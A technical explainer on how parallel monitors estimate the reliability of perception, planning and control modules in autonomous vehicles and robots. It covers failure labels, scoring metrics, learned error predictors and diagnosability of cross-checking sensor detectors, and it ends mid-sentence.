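# Parallel monitors for perception, planning and control in autonomous vehicles and robots

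## The pipeline and the idea of a parallel monitor

An autonomous vehicle or robot turns sensor data into motion through a chain of software modules called the pipeline. A parallel monitor is a separate tool that runs beside one module or the whole pipeline and estimates how far to trust its output. Engineers add monitors because a module's wrong output usually has the same format as a right one, so the next module processes both in the same way.

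Developers split driving software into modules for the same reasons they split any large program. Wulfmeier (2018), in *On Machine Learning and Structure for Mobile Robots*, lists reuse, ease of testing, separate responsibilities and interpretability, and counts seven modules in a typical robot. Perception, prediction, planning and control are enough to follow a single case.

### From camera image to brake

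Suppose a car is travelling at dusk at 50 km/h, about 14 metres per second, and a pedestrian is stepping off the kerb 40 metres ahead.

Perception receives camera images and, on many vehicles, distance measurements from lidar, which works like radar but uses light. It produces a list of objects, each with a class and a position. One entry now reads "pedestrian, 40 metres ahead, right-hand kerb". Prediction receives each update of this list and produces a likely path for each object. In this case, it predicts that the pedestrian will walk across the lane over the next few seconds. Planning uses the objects, their likely paths and the car's own position and route to produce a trajectory, which is a path with a speed at every point. To stop five metres short of the pedestrian, the car must brake at about 2.8 m/s², which is firm but ordinary. Control converts the trajectory into commands to the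 steering, throttle and brakes, and corrects them whenever the car's measured motion departs from the plan.

Now suppose that perception misses the pedestrian. The object list is one entry shorter, and nothing in it shows that an object is missing. Prediction therefore computes no path for the pedestrian. The planner checks its candidate trajectories against the listed objects, finds no collision and keeps the car at 50 km/h. This plan is sound for an empty road, and high confidence in it is justified given the list the planner received. The controller then holds the speed precisely. If perception detects the pedestrian one second late, the braking needed to stop at the same point rises to about 4.6 m/s². If it is two seconds late, the braking needed is over 13 m/s², which is more than ordinary tyres can deliver.

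Small robots have the same weakness. In *Introspective Perception*, Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016) flew a drone through forest using a camera, a depth map, a planner and a path-following controller in sequence. They warned that overconfident perception output in such a chain leads to catastrophic failure downstream. In *Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems*, Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman (2023) cite a fatal example from the road, the Uber test vehicle that in 2018 failed to detect and track a woman with a bicycle correctly and killed her. Most work on monitors addresses perception because its errors can have such consequences, though a planner can also choose badly from a correct list of objects, and a controller can fail to follow a good trajectory on ice.

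### A second judgement, outside the data flow

Safety monitors are older than learned perception. In *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024) illustrate the classic kind with a factory robot that must never hit a person. A laser measures the distance to the nearest obstacle, and the monitor compares it with the robot's braking distance. This rule is easy to write because the laser measures the relevant distance directly, but no such rule exists for pixels. A car that stopped for everything its laser detected would hardly get through traffic, and telling a pedestrian from a moving vehicle requires the learned perception whose errors the monitor is supposed to catch. Newer monitors therefore have to check the output of perception, which traditional monitors mostly used without checking.

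Roboticists call this assessment of a system's own reliability "introspection". Daftry and colleagues take their design principle from Morris's *Robotic Introspection for Exploration and Mapping of Subterranean Environments* (2007), in which introspection runs outside the path that carries data from module to module. It observes that path and sends an estimate of reliability to the part of the robot that decides what to do.

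Because the monitor sits outside the data flow, the pipeline behaves as it would without one as long as the monitor raises no alarm. A separate safety team can build the monitor after the module is finished and replace it without changing the module. Ferreira and colleagues compare this with training one network both to answer and to decline to answer. They grant that joint training can improve performance on a given task, but every change to the monitor then means retraining the whole model. Once an alarm triggers a fallback (slowing down, stopping, handing over to a human), however, the monitor does affect motion, and a needless emergency stop on a motorway is itself a hazard. Being outside the data flow also doesn't make the monitor independent, since it may well receive the same dark image from the same camera.

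A monitor can read four things:

- **The raw input.** The monitor estimates from the image alone whether the module is likely to fail on it. It needs no access to the module's internals, but it may also miss weaknesses peculiar to that module.
- **The module's internal values.** These are the activations inside a neural network, and they carry a good deal of information about how the network has processed the input. Ferreira and colleagues found no agreement on which layer to read; the best choice varies from dataset to dataset.
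- **The output.** A pedestrian who appears, vanishes and reappears in consecutive frames is suspicious whatever the image looks like. Output is cheap to check, though it holds less detail than the layers before it.
- **A second source of information**, such as another camera or a lidar. This works well for questions of geometry (is there something solid at that spot?) and poorly for questions of pure category.

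Many monitors combine several of these. In all of them, redundancy means a second judgement rather than spare hardware, such as a backup camera for when the first one breaks. The second judgement helps when the camera works but the detector misinterprets the image.

### The module's own confidence

Most learned modules already report some confidence in their output, so a monitor is worth adding only if it is more useful than these built-in uncertainty estimates. The estimates come in three common forms.

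A classifier's scores come from the network's last step, the softmax, which converts raw outputs into one positive number per class, all adding up to one. Developers often treat the largest score as the probability that the answer is right, but the softmax only rescales the outputs, and Ferreira and colleagues note that the scores are often overconfident.

An ensemble is a set of models that differ in design or training and process the same input. The more their answers disagree, the higher the uncertainty, but the system has to run every model.

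During training, dropout switches off random parts of a network so that it does not come to depend on any single part. Dropout sampling keeps dropout on during operation and runs the same image through the network many times. The spread of the answers serves as the measure of uncertainty.

All three rely on the same kind of model as the one that may be making the mistake. Measuring how much that matters requires a way to score a monitor.

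### Scoring a monitor on 100 cases

Scoring starts with failure labels, which record whether or how badly the module went wrong on each past input. A missed pedestrian is obviously a failure, but every predicted steering angle is off by some amount, so someone has to decide how much error counts as failure.

Suppose a perception module processes 100 images and fails on 10 of them, and the monitor gives each image a risk score.

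| Monitor's risk score | Failures | Successes |
|---|---|---|
| High | 6 | 9 |
| Middle | 3 | 18 |
| Low | 1 | 63 |
| Total | 10 | 90 |

If the monitor raises an alarm only at high scores, it catches 6 of the 10 failures, a detection rate of 60%, and raises an alarm on 9 of the 90 successes, a false alarm rate of 10%. Lowering the threshold to include middle scores increases the detection rate to 90% and the false alarm rate to 30%. Which threshold is better depends on how harmful a missed failure is compared with a needless stop.

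AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) describes the monitor without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success, with a tie counting as half. The table contains 10 × 90 = 900 failure-success pairs. The failure scores higher in 675 pairs and the two tie in 171, so AUROC is (675 + 85.5) / 900, or about 0.85. Random scoring would give 0.5, and a perfect monitor would give 1.

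None of these figures reflects how rare failures are, which matters a great deal on the road. In the table, 6 of the 15 high-score alarms are real. If the same monitor, with the same two rates, watched a module that fails on one in 1,000 images, then in 10,000 images it would catch 6 of 10 failures and raise 999 false alarms, and its AUROC would still be 0.85. Ferreira and colleagues therefore list precision, the share of alarms that are real, among the measures to report, and prefer a curve that includes it when failures and successes differ greatly in number.

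Ferreira and colleagues also argue that tests of monitors should count the module's actual errors, as the table does. Many researchers instead use out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs unlike the module's training data, and count an alarm on any such input as a success. But an object detector may cope well with an unfamiliar snowy street and miss a pedestrian on a familiar one. Some actual errors also hardly matter. For example, labelling a tree as a street lamp may not change the car's behaviour.

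### How the idea took shape

Daftry and colleagues trace introspection in robotics to Morris, whose robots explored mines, tunnels and other underground spaces, some flooded or full of smoke. Morris was concerned with more than perception. A robot could lose track of its own condition because of an external disturbance, a hardware failure or false assumptions in its software. In his framework, the robot modeled and monitored its own computational state to choose how to react.

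In 2013 Grimmett, Paul and colleagues, in *Knowing When We Don’t Know*, gave the word a narrower meaning. They wanted classifiers that are uncertain when they are wrong, and they showed that the usual accuracy measures do not reveal which ones are. They trained five classifiers to separate two German road signs, "stop" and "lorries prohibited". All five did so almost perfectly, with recall (the share of the target signs found) between 0.965 and 0.995. Then they presented signs of five other kinds, for which both available answers were wrong, and measured doubt by normalised entropy,

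$$H_N = -\sum_{i} p_i \log_{|C|} p_i ,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability assigned to class $i$ and $|C|$ is the number of classes. It runs from 0 for complete certainty to 1 for an even split.

LogitBoost, a method that adds up many weak classifiers, had an average entropy between 0.007 and 0.021 on the five unknown signs. An entropy of 0.015 corresponds to a probability of about 99.9% for one of the two wrong answers. Gaussian process classifiers average over all the models compatible with the training data instead of picking the best one. The more flexible of the two tested had entropies between 0.26 and 0.80. In a separate test on traffic lights in Paris, the Gaussian process versions were again less certain when wrong, but also less certain about many correct answers.

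The gap between the methods is large, but even the better one is overconfident when it is wrong. An entropy of 0.26 still corresponds to a probability of roughly 96% for a wrong sign. These were also small tests on cropped images, with methods that predate deep learning in cars, so the numbers are little guide to how a current detector would perform. The tests still show that two classifiers with nearly equal accuracy can differ widely in how confident they are when they fail.

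Grimmett and colleagues looked for that quality inside the classifier. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*, moved the judgement outside it. Their complaint was that vision systems fail abruptly and without warning, and their method, ALERT, predicts the likely accuracy or failure of a variety of such systems, including ones that label every region of an image. Daftry and colleagues, who followed the same route, explained why it might work: recognising an input as difficult can be feasible even where the correct answer is out of reach. (A person can tell that a photograph of a number plate is too blurred to read without being able to read the plate.)

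In 2018, Wulfmeier separated two kinds of work. The first examines and extends the model itself, and includes most work on built-in uncertainty. The second, redundancy, uses parallel streams of information to examine a model's predictions. As examples of redundancy, he cited a tool by Gurău and colleagues for perception, one by Daftry and colleagues for the path from perception to planning, and one by Fridman and colleagues for control. These tools are grouped by what they check, which may differ from what they take as input. The monitor of Daftry and colleagues takes only camera images as input, but its failure labels record whether the drone's candidate flight paths were correctly classed as safe or unsafe.

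Wulfmeier also suggested using disagreement between redundant modules to train them, not just to raise an alarm. Training could, for instance, change how much uncertainty a module reports in future. As an example, he cited a method by Pei and colleagues that retrains whichever networks disagree with the majority, and he pointed out that it assumes the majority is right.

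## Predicting perception errors with a second model

The early monitors of Zhang and colleagues and of Daftry and colleagues predicted whether the module would fail on a given input. In *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, Rabiee and Biswas (2023) wanted to estimate how large the error would be, and they wanted the robot to collect its own training data while driving. Their formulation also covers the earlier monitors, since a failure is an error above some threshold.

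### The learning problem

A perception function $F$ takes a sensor reading $z$ and returns an estimate $\hat{x}$ of something in the world whose true value is $x$. For a stereo camera, $z$ is a pair of images and $\hat{x}$ could be the distance to the nearest obstacle. The estimate is off by an error $\delta x$:

$$\hat{x} = F(z) = x + \delta x, \qquad \delta x \sim \phi(z)$$

The right-hand part means that the error is drawn at random from a distribution $\phi$ that changes with the input. Many perception systems instead assume a fixed distribution, such as a bell curve with the same width for every image. This assumption suits a stereo camera poorly, because the same camera may be accurate to a few centimetres on a brick wall but off by metres on a bare white one.

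The monitor is a second function, which approximates $\phi$ for the current input:

$$\hat{\phi} = I(F)[z]$$

Here $I(F)$ stands for the monitor of one particular $F$. While the robot drives, the monitor receives $z$ and nothing else. It has no access to the true value and does not need the module's answer, so the two can run at the same time. (In the general version, $F$ and its monitor also receive earlier estimates from other modules. A pedestrian tracker, for example, combines the current image with a detector's bounding boxes and the pedestrians' last known positions. For functions that use only raw sensor data, this second input drops out.)

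In practice the monitor is a neural network trained on past inputs and the error that $F$ made on each. Training adjusts the network so that the distributions it outputs match the recorded errors as closely as possible. The mismatch is measured by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ more.

Rabiee and Biswas expect the monitor to need a much smaller network than the module, because recognising a difficult input is easier than processing it correctly. Catastrophic failures are rare in a well-developed robot, but small errors happen all the time, and some catastrophes are just many small errors at once. The monitor can therefore learn about such catastrophes from harmless errors, without a large collection of accidents.

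### Where failure labels come from

All of this depends on knowing $\delta x$ for past inputs, which requires some stand-in for the true value $x$.

Human annotators can supply the correct output by drawing a box around every pedestrian or assigning a class to every pixel, and a program then compares the module's output with theirs. Large driving datasets already contain such annotations, so researchers can often build a monitor without collecting anything new. But annotation is expensive, and a monitor trained this way is accurate only in the kinds of environment that somebody has annotated.

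A better sensor can also supply the stand-in. Suppose a delivery robot carries a stereo camera and, for training purposes, a lidar, and is approaching a parked van. Stereo vision finds the same point in the left and the right image and computes the distance from how far the point has shifted between them:

$$\text{distance} = \frac{f \, b}{d}$$

where $f$ is the focal length in pixels, $b$ the gap between the cameras and $d$ the shift in pixels. With $f = 700$ and $b = 0.12$ metres, a point 5 metres away shifts by 16.8 pixels. But the side of the van is smooth and uniform, so the algorithm matches the wrong points, measures a shift of 10.5 pixels and returns 8 metres. The gap becomes a label in five steps:

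1. The lidar measures 5 metres to the van.
2. A program converts the lidar point into the camera's coordinates, so that both distances belong to the same pixel.
3. It subtracts the lidar distance from the stereo distance: 8 − 5 = +3 metres.
4. It compares the result with a tolerance, say 1 metre. Three metres is outside it, so the reading counts as a failure. The plus sign means that the van looks farther away than it is. Rabiee and Biswas call this a false negative, since the robot would treat the ground between 5 and 8 metres as free. A gap of −3 metres would be a false positive, an obstacle where there is none.
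5. The program stores the patch of image around that pixel with the label "false negative".

After training on many such patches, the monitor can estimate from the image alone that a smooth, uniform surface is likely to produce a false negative. For depth, Rabiee and Biswas simplify the error distribution to three flat steps. Suppose the tolerance is 1 metre, the camera's range is 11 metres, and the network gives a new patch a 60% probability of a false negative, 10% of a false positive and 30% of a correct reading. Spreading each probability evenly over its range gives a density of 0.06 per metre for errors between +1 and +11 metres, 0.01 per metre between −11 and −1, and 0.15 per metre between −1 and +1. This is crude, because an error of 2 metres is as likely as one of 10, but it is easier to learn than a smooth curve and still useful for predicting collisions.

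The robot needs the lidar only for training, so a few robots in a fleet can carry the expensive sensor and the rest can use the trained monitor without it. The reference can also be a slow algorithm that reconstructs the scene from a whole recording. It can run overnight and supply distances that the robot could not compute in real time.

The weak point is the assumption that the reference is right. If $\hat{x}'$ is the reference value, the recorded error is

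$$\hat{x} - \hat{x}' = (\hat{x} - x) - (\hat{x}' - x),$$

which is the module's error minus the reference's error. Suppose the robot faces a glass door 5 metres away, with a wall 3 metres behind it. The stereo camera picks up the stickers on the glass and correctly returns 5 metres. The laser passes through the glass and returns 8. The label is −3 metres, a false positive, and a monitor trained on enough such labels will raise alarms at glass doors that the camera detected correctly.

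A third kind of label comes from hindsight and can work without a second sensor. Suppose a robot is driving towards a lamp post. It estimates from all its images so far that the post was 7 metres ahead two seconds ago. It has driven 2 metres since, so the post must now be 5 metres ahead. If the latest image pair alone gives 8 metres, that reading is off by 3 metres. The comparison works because the hindsight estimate draws on many views rather than a single moment.

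Rabiee and Biswas assume that estimates of a past state improve as more data arrives. This is reasonable for a stationary object such as a lamp post. If the object is a pedestrian who has since moved, comparing the original estimate with the refined one requires a model of that movement. Without it, the comparison will record a perception error where there was none. An error that repeats identically in every frame is a worse problem, because the refined estimate contains it too, so the comparison doesn't reveal it.

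### Obstacle detection, patch by patch

The scheme with the second sensor goes back to *IVOA* (introspective vision for obstacle avoidance; Rabiee and Biswas, 2019), which used a Clearpath Jackal, a small wheeled robot with a stereo camera. The module under test checked points on the ground ahead and decided whether the space within 10 centimetres of each was free. The same check on data from a Kinect, an inexpensive infrared depth camera, served as the reference.

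| Kinect | Stereo camera | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Free | True negative |
| Free | Obstacle | False positive |
| Obstacle | Free | False negative |
| Obstacle | Obstacle | True positive |

They steered the robot by joystick for more than 1.4 kilometres, through several buildings and over asphalt, concrete and tile, both wet and dry. This produced 120,000 frames and about six million labelled patches without human annotation. The monitor, a standard image-classification network, takes a patch of 100 by 100 pixels and outputs a probability for each of the four labels. Running it on overlapping patches gives a map of where in the image the module is likely to fail, and how. The monitor uses the image from only one of the two cameras, so it cannot repeat the stereo calculation and has to rely on what difficult surfaces look like.

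On separate test drives, the monitor's accuracy averaged about 90% over the four labels. Rabiee and Biswas then applied dropout sampling to the monitor itself, with 20 passes per patch. Discarding the 30% of patches on which its answers varied most raised the accuracy above 96%. But a robot still has to drive past the discarded patches, so it needs a default for them. The average over four labels also doesn't show how many false alarms the monitor would raise where failures are rare. The test drives covered the same types of terrain as the training drives, so the results apply only to familiar terrain.

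The monitor was also useful for debugging. Rabiee and Biswas grouped the patches with predicted failures by the network's internal representation of them and obtained two clusters. One contained reflections and glare, and the other contained the dark strips at the foot of walls, although the network had not been given either category.

They also replaced the obstacle detector with ELAS, which computes depth for every pixel, and retrained the monitor. In one scene both detectors mistook a reflection on the floor tiles for an obstacle, but only the first detector missed a wall without texture. Each monitor correctly predicted its own detector's results. This is good evidence that such a monitor learns the weaknesses of a particular module, so it needs retraining whenever that module changes. If a software update enabled the first detector to find walls without texture, the old monitor would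 still predict errors there. In 2023 Rabiee and Biswas suggested that fine-tuning the monitor should be enough after a small update, assuming that small updates leave the pattern of errors mostly unchanged.

Sunlight interferes with the Kinect's infrared camera, so the robot could collect labels only indoors or, when there was little sun, outdoors. Glare was one of the two main sources of error, so labels were missing for some of the conditions in which the monitor would be most useful. A lidar would remove most of this problem but costs more.

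### Visual localisation and mapping

In simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM), a robot maps its surroundings while working out its own position on the map. A visual SLAM system has a front end, which finds distinctive points in each image and matches them across images, and a back end, which computes the camera positions and the map that best explain the matches. Rabiee and Biswas built a monitor for the front end of ORB-SLAM, a widely used visual SLAM system.

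The monitor predicts the reprojection error, which is the distance in pixels between where the front end locates a point in the image and where the point should appear, given its position on the map and the camera's position. If the point should appear at column 400, row 300, and the front end locates it at column 403, row 304, the error is 5 pixels. To create the training labels, the back end first combines many images into one solution, and the program then measures how far each point found by the front end lies from where that solution puts it. To guard against bad solutions, Rabiee and Biswas kept only camera movements that agreed statistically with a separate lidar-based SLAM system, so the labels still depended partly on a better sensor. A statistical interpolation then filled in the pixels between the points, and the monitor learned to predict the resulting error map from the image.

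It found that the robot's own shadow was one source of error. A shadow has crisp corners, which the front end can match very well from one image to the next. But the shadow moves with the robot, and the back end assumes that the points it uses are stationary. Hand-written checks for blur or lack of texture would not flag such corners.

The monitor does not raise an alarm in this design. Its prediction determines how much influence each point has on the back end's solution. The back end normally penalises small errors by their square and errors beyond a threshold $\theta$ more gently, and the monitor sets that threshold for each point:

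$$\theta = \frac{1 - c}{1 + c} \, \theta_{\max}$$

where $c$ is the predicted error on a scale from 0 to 1. A point with $c = 0$ keeps the full threshold, one with $c = 0.5$ gets a third of it, and one with $c = 1$ has no influence. This departs from the principle that a monitor sits outside the data flow. The map is better when the prediction is right, but when it is wrong the map gets worse, and no alarm marks the moment.

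Rabiee and Biswas compared the original system with the monitored one on two public datasets, on more than 60 kilometres of simulated city driving, and on more than 7 kilometres with the Jackal around a campus.

| Data | Position error, original | Position error, with monitor | Distance between tracking failures, original | Distance between tracking failures, with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (road driving) | 0.77% | 0.77% | no failures | no failures |
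| EuRoC (indoor drone flights) | 5.64% | 4.74% | one failure in total | one failure in total |
| Simulated city | 18.20% | 12.25% | 313 m | 450 m |
| Campus | 9.20% | 5.85% | 357 m | 621 m |

The monitor made almost no difference where the original system already worked well. On the campus data, which was full of glare, shadows and passers-by, the robot drove 74% farther between failures with the monitor. The table may understate the gain in accuracy, because position error counts only the stretches where a system kept track, and the original system lost track more often on the hard stretches. On two simulated routes with fast turns, tracking failed more often with the monitor than without it, because the monitor gave little weight to points on the asphalt near the car and the turns brought too few new points into view to replace them.

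Both the simulated and the campus tests drew training and test drives from the same range of conditions. *Learn from Experience* (Gurău and colleagues, 2018) relies on this kind of familiarity. According to Rabiee and Biswas, the group's monitor takes the robot's location as input along with the sensor data, and learns from earlier failures in the same environment. *Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment* (Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub, 2020) reports that the group applied the method to pedestrian detection on repeated visits to the same places.

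Location can help predict perception errors that a single image gives no sign of. Suppose a detector regularly misses people at one junction because they step out from between parked vans. An image of the junction taken a moment earlier looks ordinary, but a record of past misses there would show the risk. A bus or a delivery robot on a fixed route could build up such a record quickly. It would have no record for a street it has never visited, and an old record may be misleading after roadworks.

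### Errors pixel by pixel

Semantic segmentation assigns a class such as "road", "car" or "pedestrian" to every pixel. In *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Systems*, a doctoral thesis written at the Technical University of Munich and BMW, Kuhn (2022) trained a monitor to predict which pixels a segmentation model misclassifies. The monitor's training labels are error maps, which are simple to produce from annotated images. An error map has a 1 wherever the model's class differs from the annotator's and a 0 everywhere else.

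A model makes fewer errors on the images it was trained on than on new ones, so error maps from the segmentation model's training set would understate its errors. Kuhn used A2D2, a dataset with more than 40,000 annotated images from German cities, which was large enough to give the monitor separate training images. Kuhn trained the segmentation model on about 16,000 images and the monitor on another 16,000, and kept 4,000 each for validation and testing. This halved the number of training images available to the segmentation model, but it still reached 94.0% accuracy on the test images.

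The segmentation model has an encoder, which turns the image into features, and a decoder, which turns the features into classes. Kuhn's monitor is a second decoder on the same encoder. In a preliminary test, sharing the encoder improved the area under the ROC curve by 4.8%, and monitors trained from scratch on the raw image consistently did worse. But sharing also makes the monitor depend on the segmentation model's internals. The design can't be used if a supplier delivers the segmentation model as a sealed product, a new encoder requires a new monitor, and any detail that the encoder discards is lost to both decoders.

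Because only about 6% of pixels were wrong, Kuhn scored the monitors by the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots precision against the detection rate. Random guessing would score roughly 0.06.

| Method | All classes | Cars | Pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout sampling, 10 passes | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.58 |
| Ensemble of 5 models | 0.41 | 0.36 | 0.64 |
| Monitor | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
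| Monitor and ensemble averaged | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.61 |

The monitor's overall lead is modest, and it came last on pedestrians. Averaging the monitor with the ensemble gave the best overall result, which suggests that the two catch partly different errors. Kuhn's example images are consistent with this. Dropout sampling mostly flagged thin lines along the borders between classes, while the monitor flagged whole patches, such as the head of a pedestrian that the model had misclassified. The monitor also needs less computation, because it adds one decoder rather than nine more passes or four more models.

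Kuhn says the monitor can predict only failures whose visual pattern occurred in its training data, and he recommends a separate out-of-distribution detector for novel objects. He could also predict segmentation errors up to half a second ahead by extrapolating from a sequence of predicted error maps. A car at 50 km/h covers about 7 metres in that time. For a detector that combines several sensors, he trained one monitor per sensor and gave less weight to whichever sensor was likely to fail, which improved detection by 4.6%. The monitors' output in this system feeds back into perception, as it does in Rabiee and Biswas's mapping system.

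### One score for the whole frame

A map of doubtful pixels may be of little use to a planner, which may only need a signal of whether the current list of objects is reliable. Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (2020) therefore judged each frame as a whole in *Per-frame mAP Prediction for Continuous Performance Monitoring of Object Detection During Deployment*. They computed the mean average precision (mAP) of each annotated frame and labelled the worst frames as failures. mAP runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a detector misses objects, reports objects that don't exist or places its boxes badly. The cut-off for failure depends on the application and can be the worst 10% or 30% of frames.

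The monitor reads the last convolutional layer of the detector's feature extractor. Each channel in that layer is a grid of activations that respond to some visual pattern. The monitor computes the mean, maximum and standard deviation of every channel, which gives 1,536 numbers per image if there are 512 channels. A small classifier turns these numbers into a probability of failure. The numbers preserve how strongly a pattern occurred and how unevenly it was spread, but not where in the image it occurred.

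Rahman and colleagues trained detectors for cars and people on two driving datasets, KITTI and BDD, using a smaller and a larger feature extractor. They tested each monitor on its own dataset and on the other one.

| Detector and monitor trained on | Tested on | AUROC, smaller extractor | AUROC, larger extractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | KITTI | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| BDD | BDD | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| KITTI | BDD | 0.86 | 0.83 |
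| BDD | KITTI | 0.70 | 0.59 |

For comparison, they also tried using low average confidence from the detector as a warning of failure. On KITTI, its AUROCs were 0.32 and 0.36, which is worse than guessing. One plausible reason is that a missed pedestrian has no box, so it adds no low score to the average.

The last row of the table shows how the monitor performs when its own inputs are out of distribution. The monitor and the detector were both trained on BDD and tested on KITTI, and with the larger extractor the monitor's AUROC was 0.587, not far above chance. Rahman and colleagues emphasise that it caught 81.4% of the failures in this test, but it must also have raised many false alarms. AUROC is the probability that a random failure scores higher than a random success, which is always the case when the failure triggers an alarm and the success does not. If $f$ is the false alarm rate,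 AUROC is therefore at least 0.814 × (1 − $f$), so an AUROC of 0.587 means that $f$ is at least 28%. Rabiee and Biswas propose to keep such situations rare by letting robots collect labels wherever they operate. This is practical when the labels come from a sensor or from hindsight, but hardly so when people have to annotate every frame.

In *Online Monitoring*, the second of their 2020 papers, Rahman and colleagues instead trained the detector on one dataset and the monitor on the detector's errors on a second, then tested both on a third. The monitor therefore learned from errors the detector made on unfamiliar data. They also let the monitor use all the convolutional layers instead of only the last, and had it assess windows of ten frames, because a tiny change in viewpoint can sharply change a single frame's score. The monitor assigned each window to one of five mAP ranges, each 0.2 wide,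 and a window with an mAP below 0.4 counted as a failure.

On the unseen third dataset, the monitor's AUROC was between 0.86 and 0.93 in eight tests, compared with 0.53 to 0.75 for two simpler monitors. The monitor took 3.3 milliseconds per prediction, compared with 28 for the detector. The exact values may be unreliable because some of them contradict each other. In one test, the monitor reportedly caught 95.3% of failures at a false alarm rate of 5%, yet needed a false alarm rate of 10.9% to catch 95%. Even with such mistakes, the monitor probably outperforms the simpler ones, because the gap between them is large.

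A more serious problem is that the label can hide a failure on one class, because mean average precision (mAP) averages over classes, here vehicles and pedestrians. Suppose a street contains six cars and one pedestrian for ten frames in a row, and the detector finds every car but never the pedestrian. It scores 1 for vehicles and 0 for pedestrians, so the window's mAP is 0.5. This is above 0.4, so the window counts as a success. A monitor could therefore predict every label correctly and still give no warning about the pedestrian.

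## Checking modules against one another and locating the fault

A monitor trained on failure labels can miss a pedestrian who is absent from those labels. If the car also has a radar that detects her, a simple comparison of the two object lists exposes the miss without any labels. A consistency test like this one checks whether two outputs agree, or whether one output satisfies a rule. Unlike a learned error predictor, it has no model of what errors look like. It is harder to work out which of two conflicting outputs is wrong.

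*Monitoring and Diagnosability of Perception Systems* (Antonante, Spivak and Carlone, 2021) describes several kinds of test. The simplest checks a value against a known range, such as the accelerations the car is physically capable of. Others compare the object lists of two sensors, or compare an estimate fused from several sensors with each of its inputs. Temporal tests compare outputs from successive moments. For instance, a car travelling at 14 m/s cannot move 50 metres in a tenth of a second, so GPS readings that show it doing so are wrong. A test can also encode a rule about the world, such as that pedestrians belong on pavements and not in the middle of a highway.

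How a test is defined affects which fault it reports. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, apply three tests to each pair of object lists every 0.3 seconds, within the area that both sensors cover. The misdetection test fails if the lists differ in length. The misposition test pairs up the nearest objects and fails if any pair is at least 2.5 metres apart. The misclassification test fails if paired objects have different classes. If the camera misses the only object in view, a pedestrian, and reports a non-existent object across the road, both lists contain one object, so the misdetection test passes. The misposition test pairs the pedestrian with the non-existent object and fails, so the alarm describes a missed pedestrian as a misplaced one.

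### Three detectors, three comparisons

Suppose a camera, a radar and a lidar each have their own detector, and a pedestrian is standing 30 metres ahead. The camera detector disagrees with both the radar and lidar detectors, which agree with each other. If at most one detector is wrong, it must be the camera detector, because a fault in only the radar or only the lidar detector would explain just one of the two disagreements.

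| What is wrong | Camera–radar | Camera–lidar | Radar–lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | pass | pass | pass |
| Camera | fail | fail | pass |
| Radar | fail | pass | fail |
| Lidar | pass | fail | fail |
| Radar and lidar, same error | fail | fail | pass |
| Radar and lidar, different errors | fail | fail | fail |
| All three, same error | pass | pass | pass |

If the radar and the lidar both miss the pedestrian, the comparisons give the same results as they would for a faulty camera, so the monitor identifies the camera as faulty even though it is the only detector that is right. A car that then ignored the camera would remove the pedestrian from its object list. If the radar and the lidar make different errors, all three comparisons fail, which reveals a problem but doesn't locate it. If all three detectors miss the pedestrian, the monitor raises no alarm.

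### How many faults the results can identify

To find out how many faults a larger system can tolerate, Antonante and colleagues use a model that Preparata, Metze and Chien published in 1967 for computers whose processors check one another. It represents the system as a diagnostic graph. Each node is a module, and an arrow from one module to another means that the first tests whether the second's output is consistent with its own. The model assumes that a working module always reports its test results correctly, while a faulty module may report anything, including that its output is consistent with another faulty module's.

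A graph is $\kappa$-diagnosable if the passes and fails always identify every faulty module, provided that no more than $\kappa$ modules are faulty. According to a theorem by Hakimi and Amin (1974), on which Antonante and colleagues rely, a graph with a set $U$ of modules has this property exactly when it satisfies three conditions:

1. $\kappa \le (|U| - 1)/2$, so the faulty modules are always a minority.
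2. At least $\kappa$ other modules test each module.
3. For every whole number $p$ from 0 to $\kappa - 1$, and every group $X$ of $|U| - 2\kappa + p$ modules, the modules in $X$ together test more than $p$ modules outside $X$.

The last condition ensures that the monitor can choose between two sets of suspects. Suppose each set contains $\kappa$ modules, and $p$ modules are in both. The group $X$ consists of all the modules in neither set. These work correctly whichever set is faulty, so their test results are reliable. If they test more than $p$ modules outside the group, at least one of those modules is in only one of the two sets, and its test result determines which set is faulty.

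Three detectors that all test one another satisfy every condition for $\kappa = 1$. Identifying two faults takes at least five modules, and identifying three takes seven. The theorem allows faulty modules to agree with one another, so among five detectors that all test one another, three working ones can still outvote two that make the same mistake. But thick fog, for example, could affect most of the detectors at once, which would exceed the limit.

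Antonante and colleagues applied the model to Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. Their graph contained the camera, radar and lidar detectors and the fusion module that merges their results. Comparing these four modules can identify at most one fault. Adding the outputs from a second moment doubled the number of nodes and raised the limit to two. However, each node represents one module at one moment, so a camera detector that misses the same truck at both moments counts as two faults. For lasting errors, the guarantee therefore still covers only one module. The fusion module is also a weak check on the three detectors, because its output depends on theirs.

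### Results in simulation

Antonante and colleagues tested their monitor, PerSyS, on a simulated scene modelled on a 2020 crash in Taiwan, in which a Tesla on Autopilot drove into an overturned truck. They ran 40 simulations in varied conditions, half of them with a truck blocking the car's lane. Apollo's perception missed the truck in 70% of the simulations that had one, which led to 14 collisions. The average time from failure to impact was between 3.7 and 4.2 seconds. PerSyS rated an inconsistency as severe if it concerned an object in the car's own lane.

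They conclude that PerSyS would have prevented nearly all the accidents. Their figures for correct severe alarms range from 91.5% in rain to 100% in clear weather at noon, and those for false severe alarms from 8.5% to 0%. The two figures add up to 100% in every scenario, which suggests that they measure the share of severe alarms that were justified (the monitor's precision), not the share of collisions it would have caught. The false alarms in rain occurred because Apollo mistook patches of wet road for obstacles. PerSyS correctly detected that the modules disagreed, but the vehicle would not have needed to stop.

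The guarantee also depends on how reliable the tests are. The 2022 system distinguishes 16 kinds of fault. Each of the four object lists can have an object too many or too few, a misplaced object or a misclassified one, and each of the four modules can have a fault of its own. Antonante and colleagues calculated how many simultaneous faults its 18 tests could identify under different assumptions:

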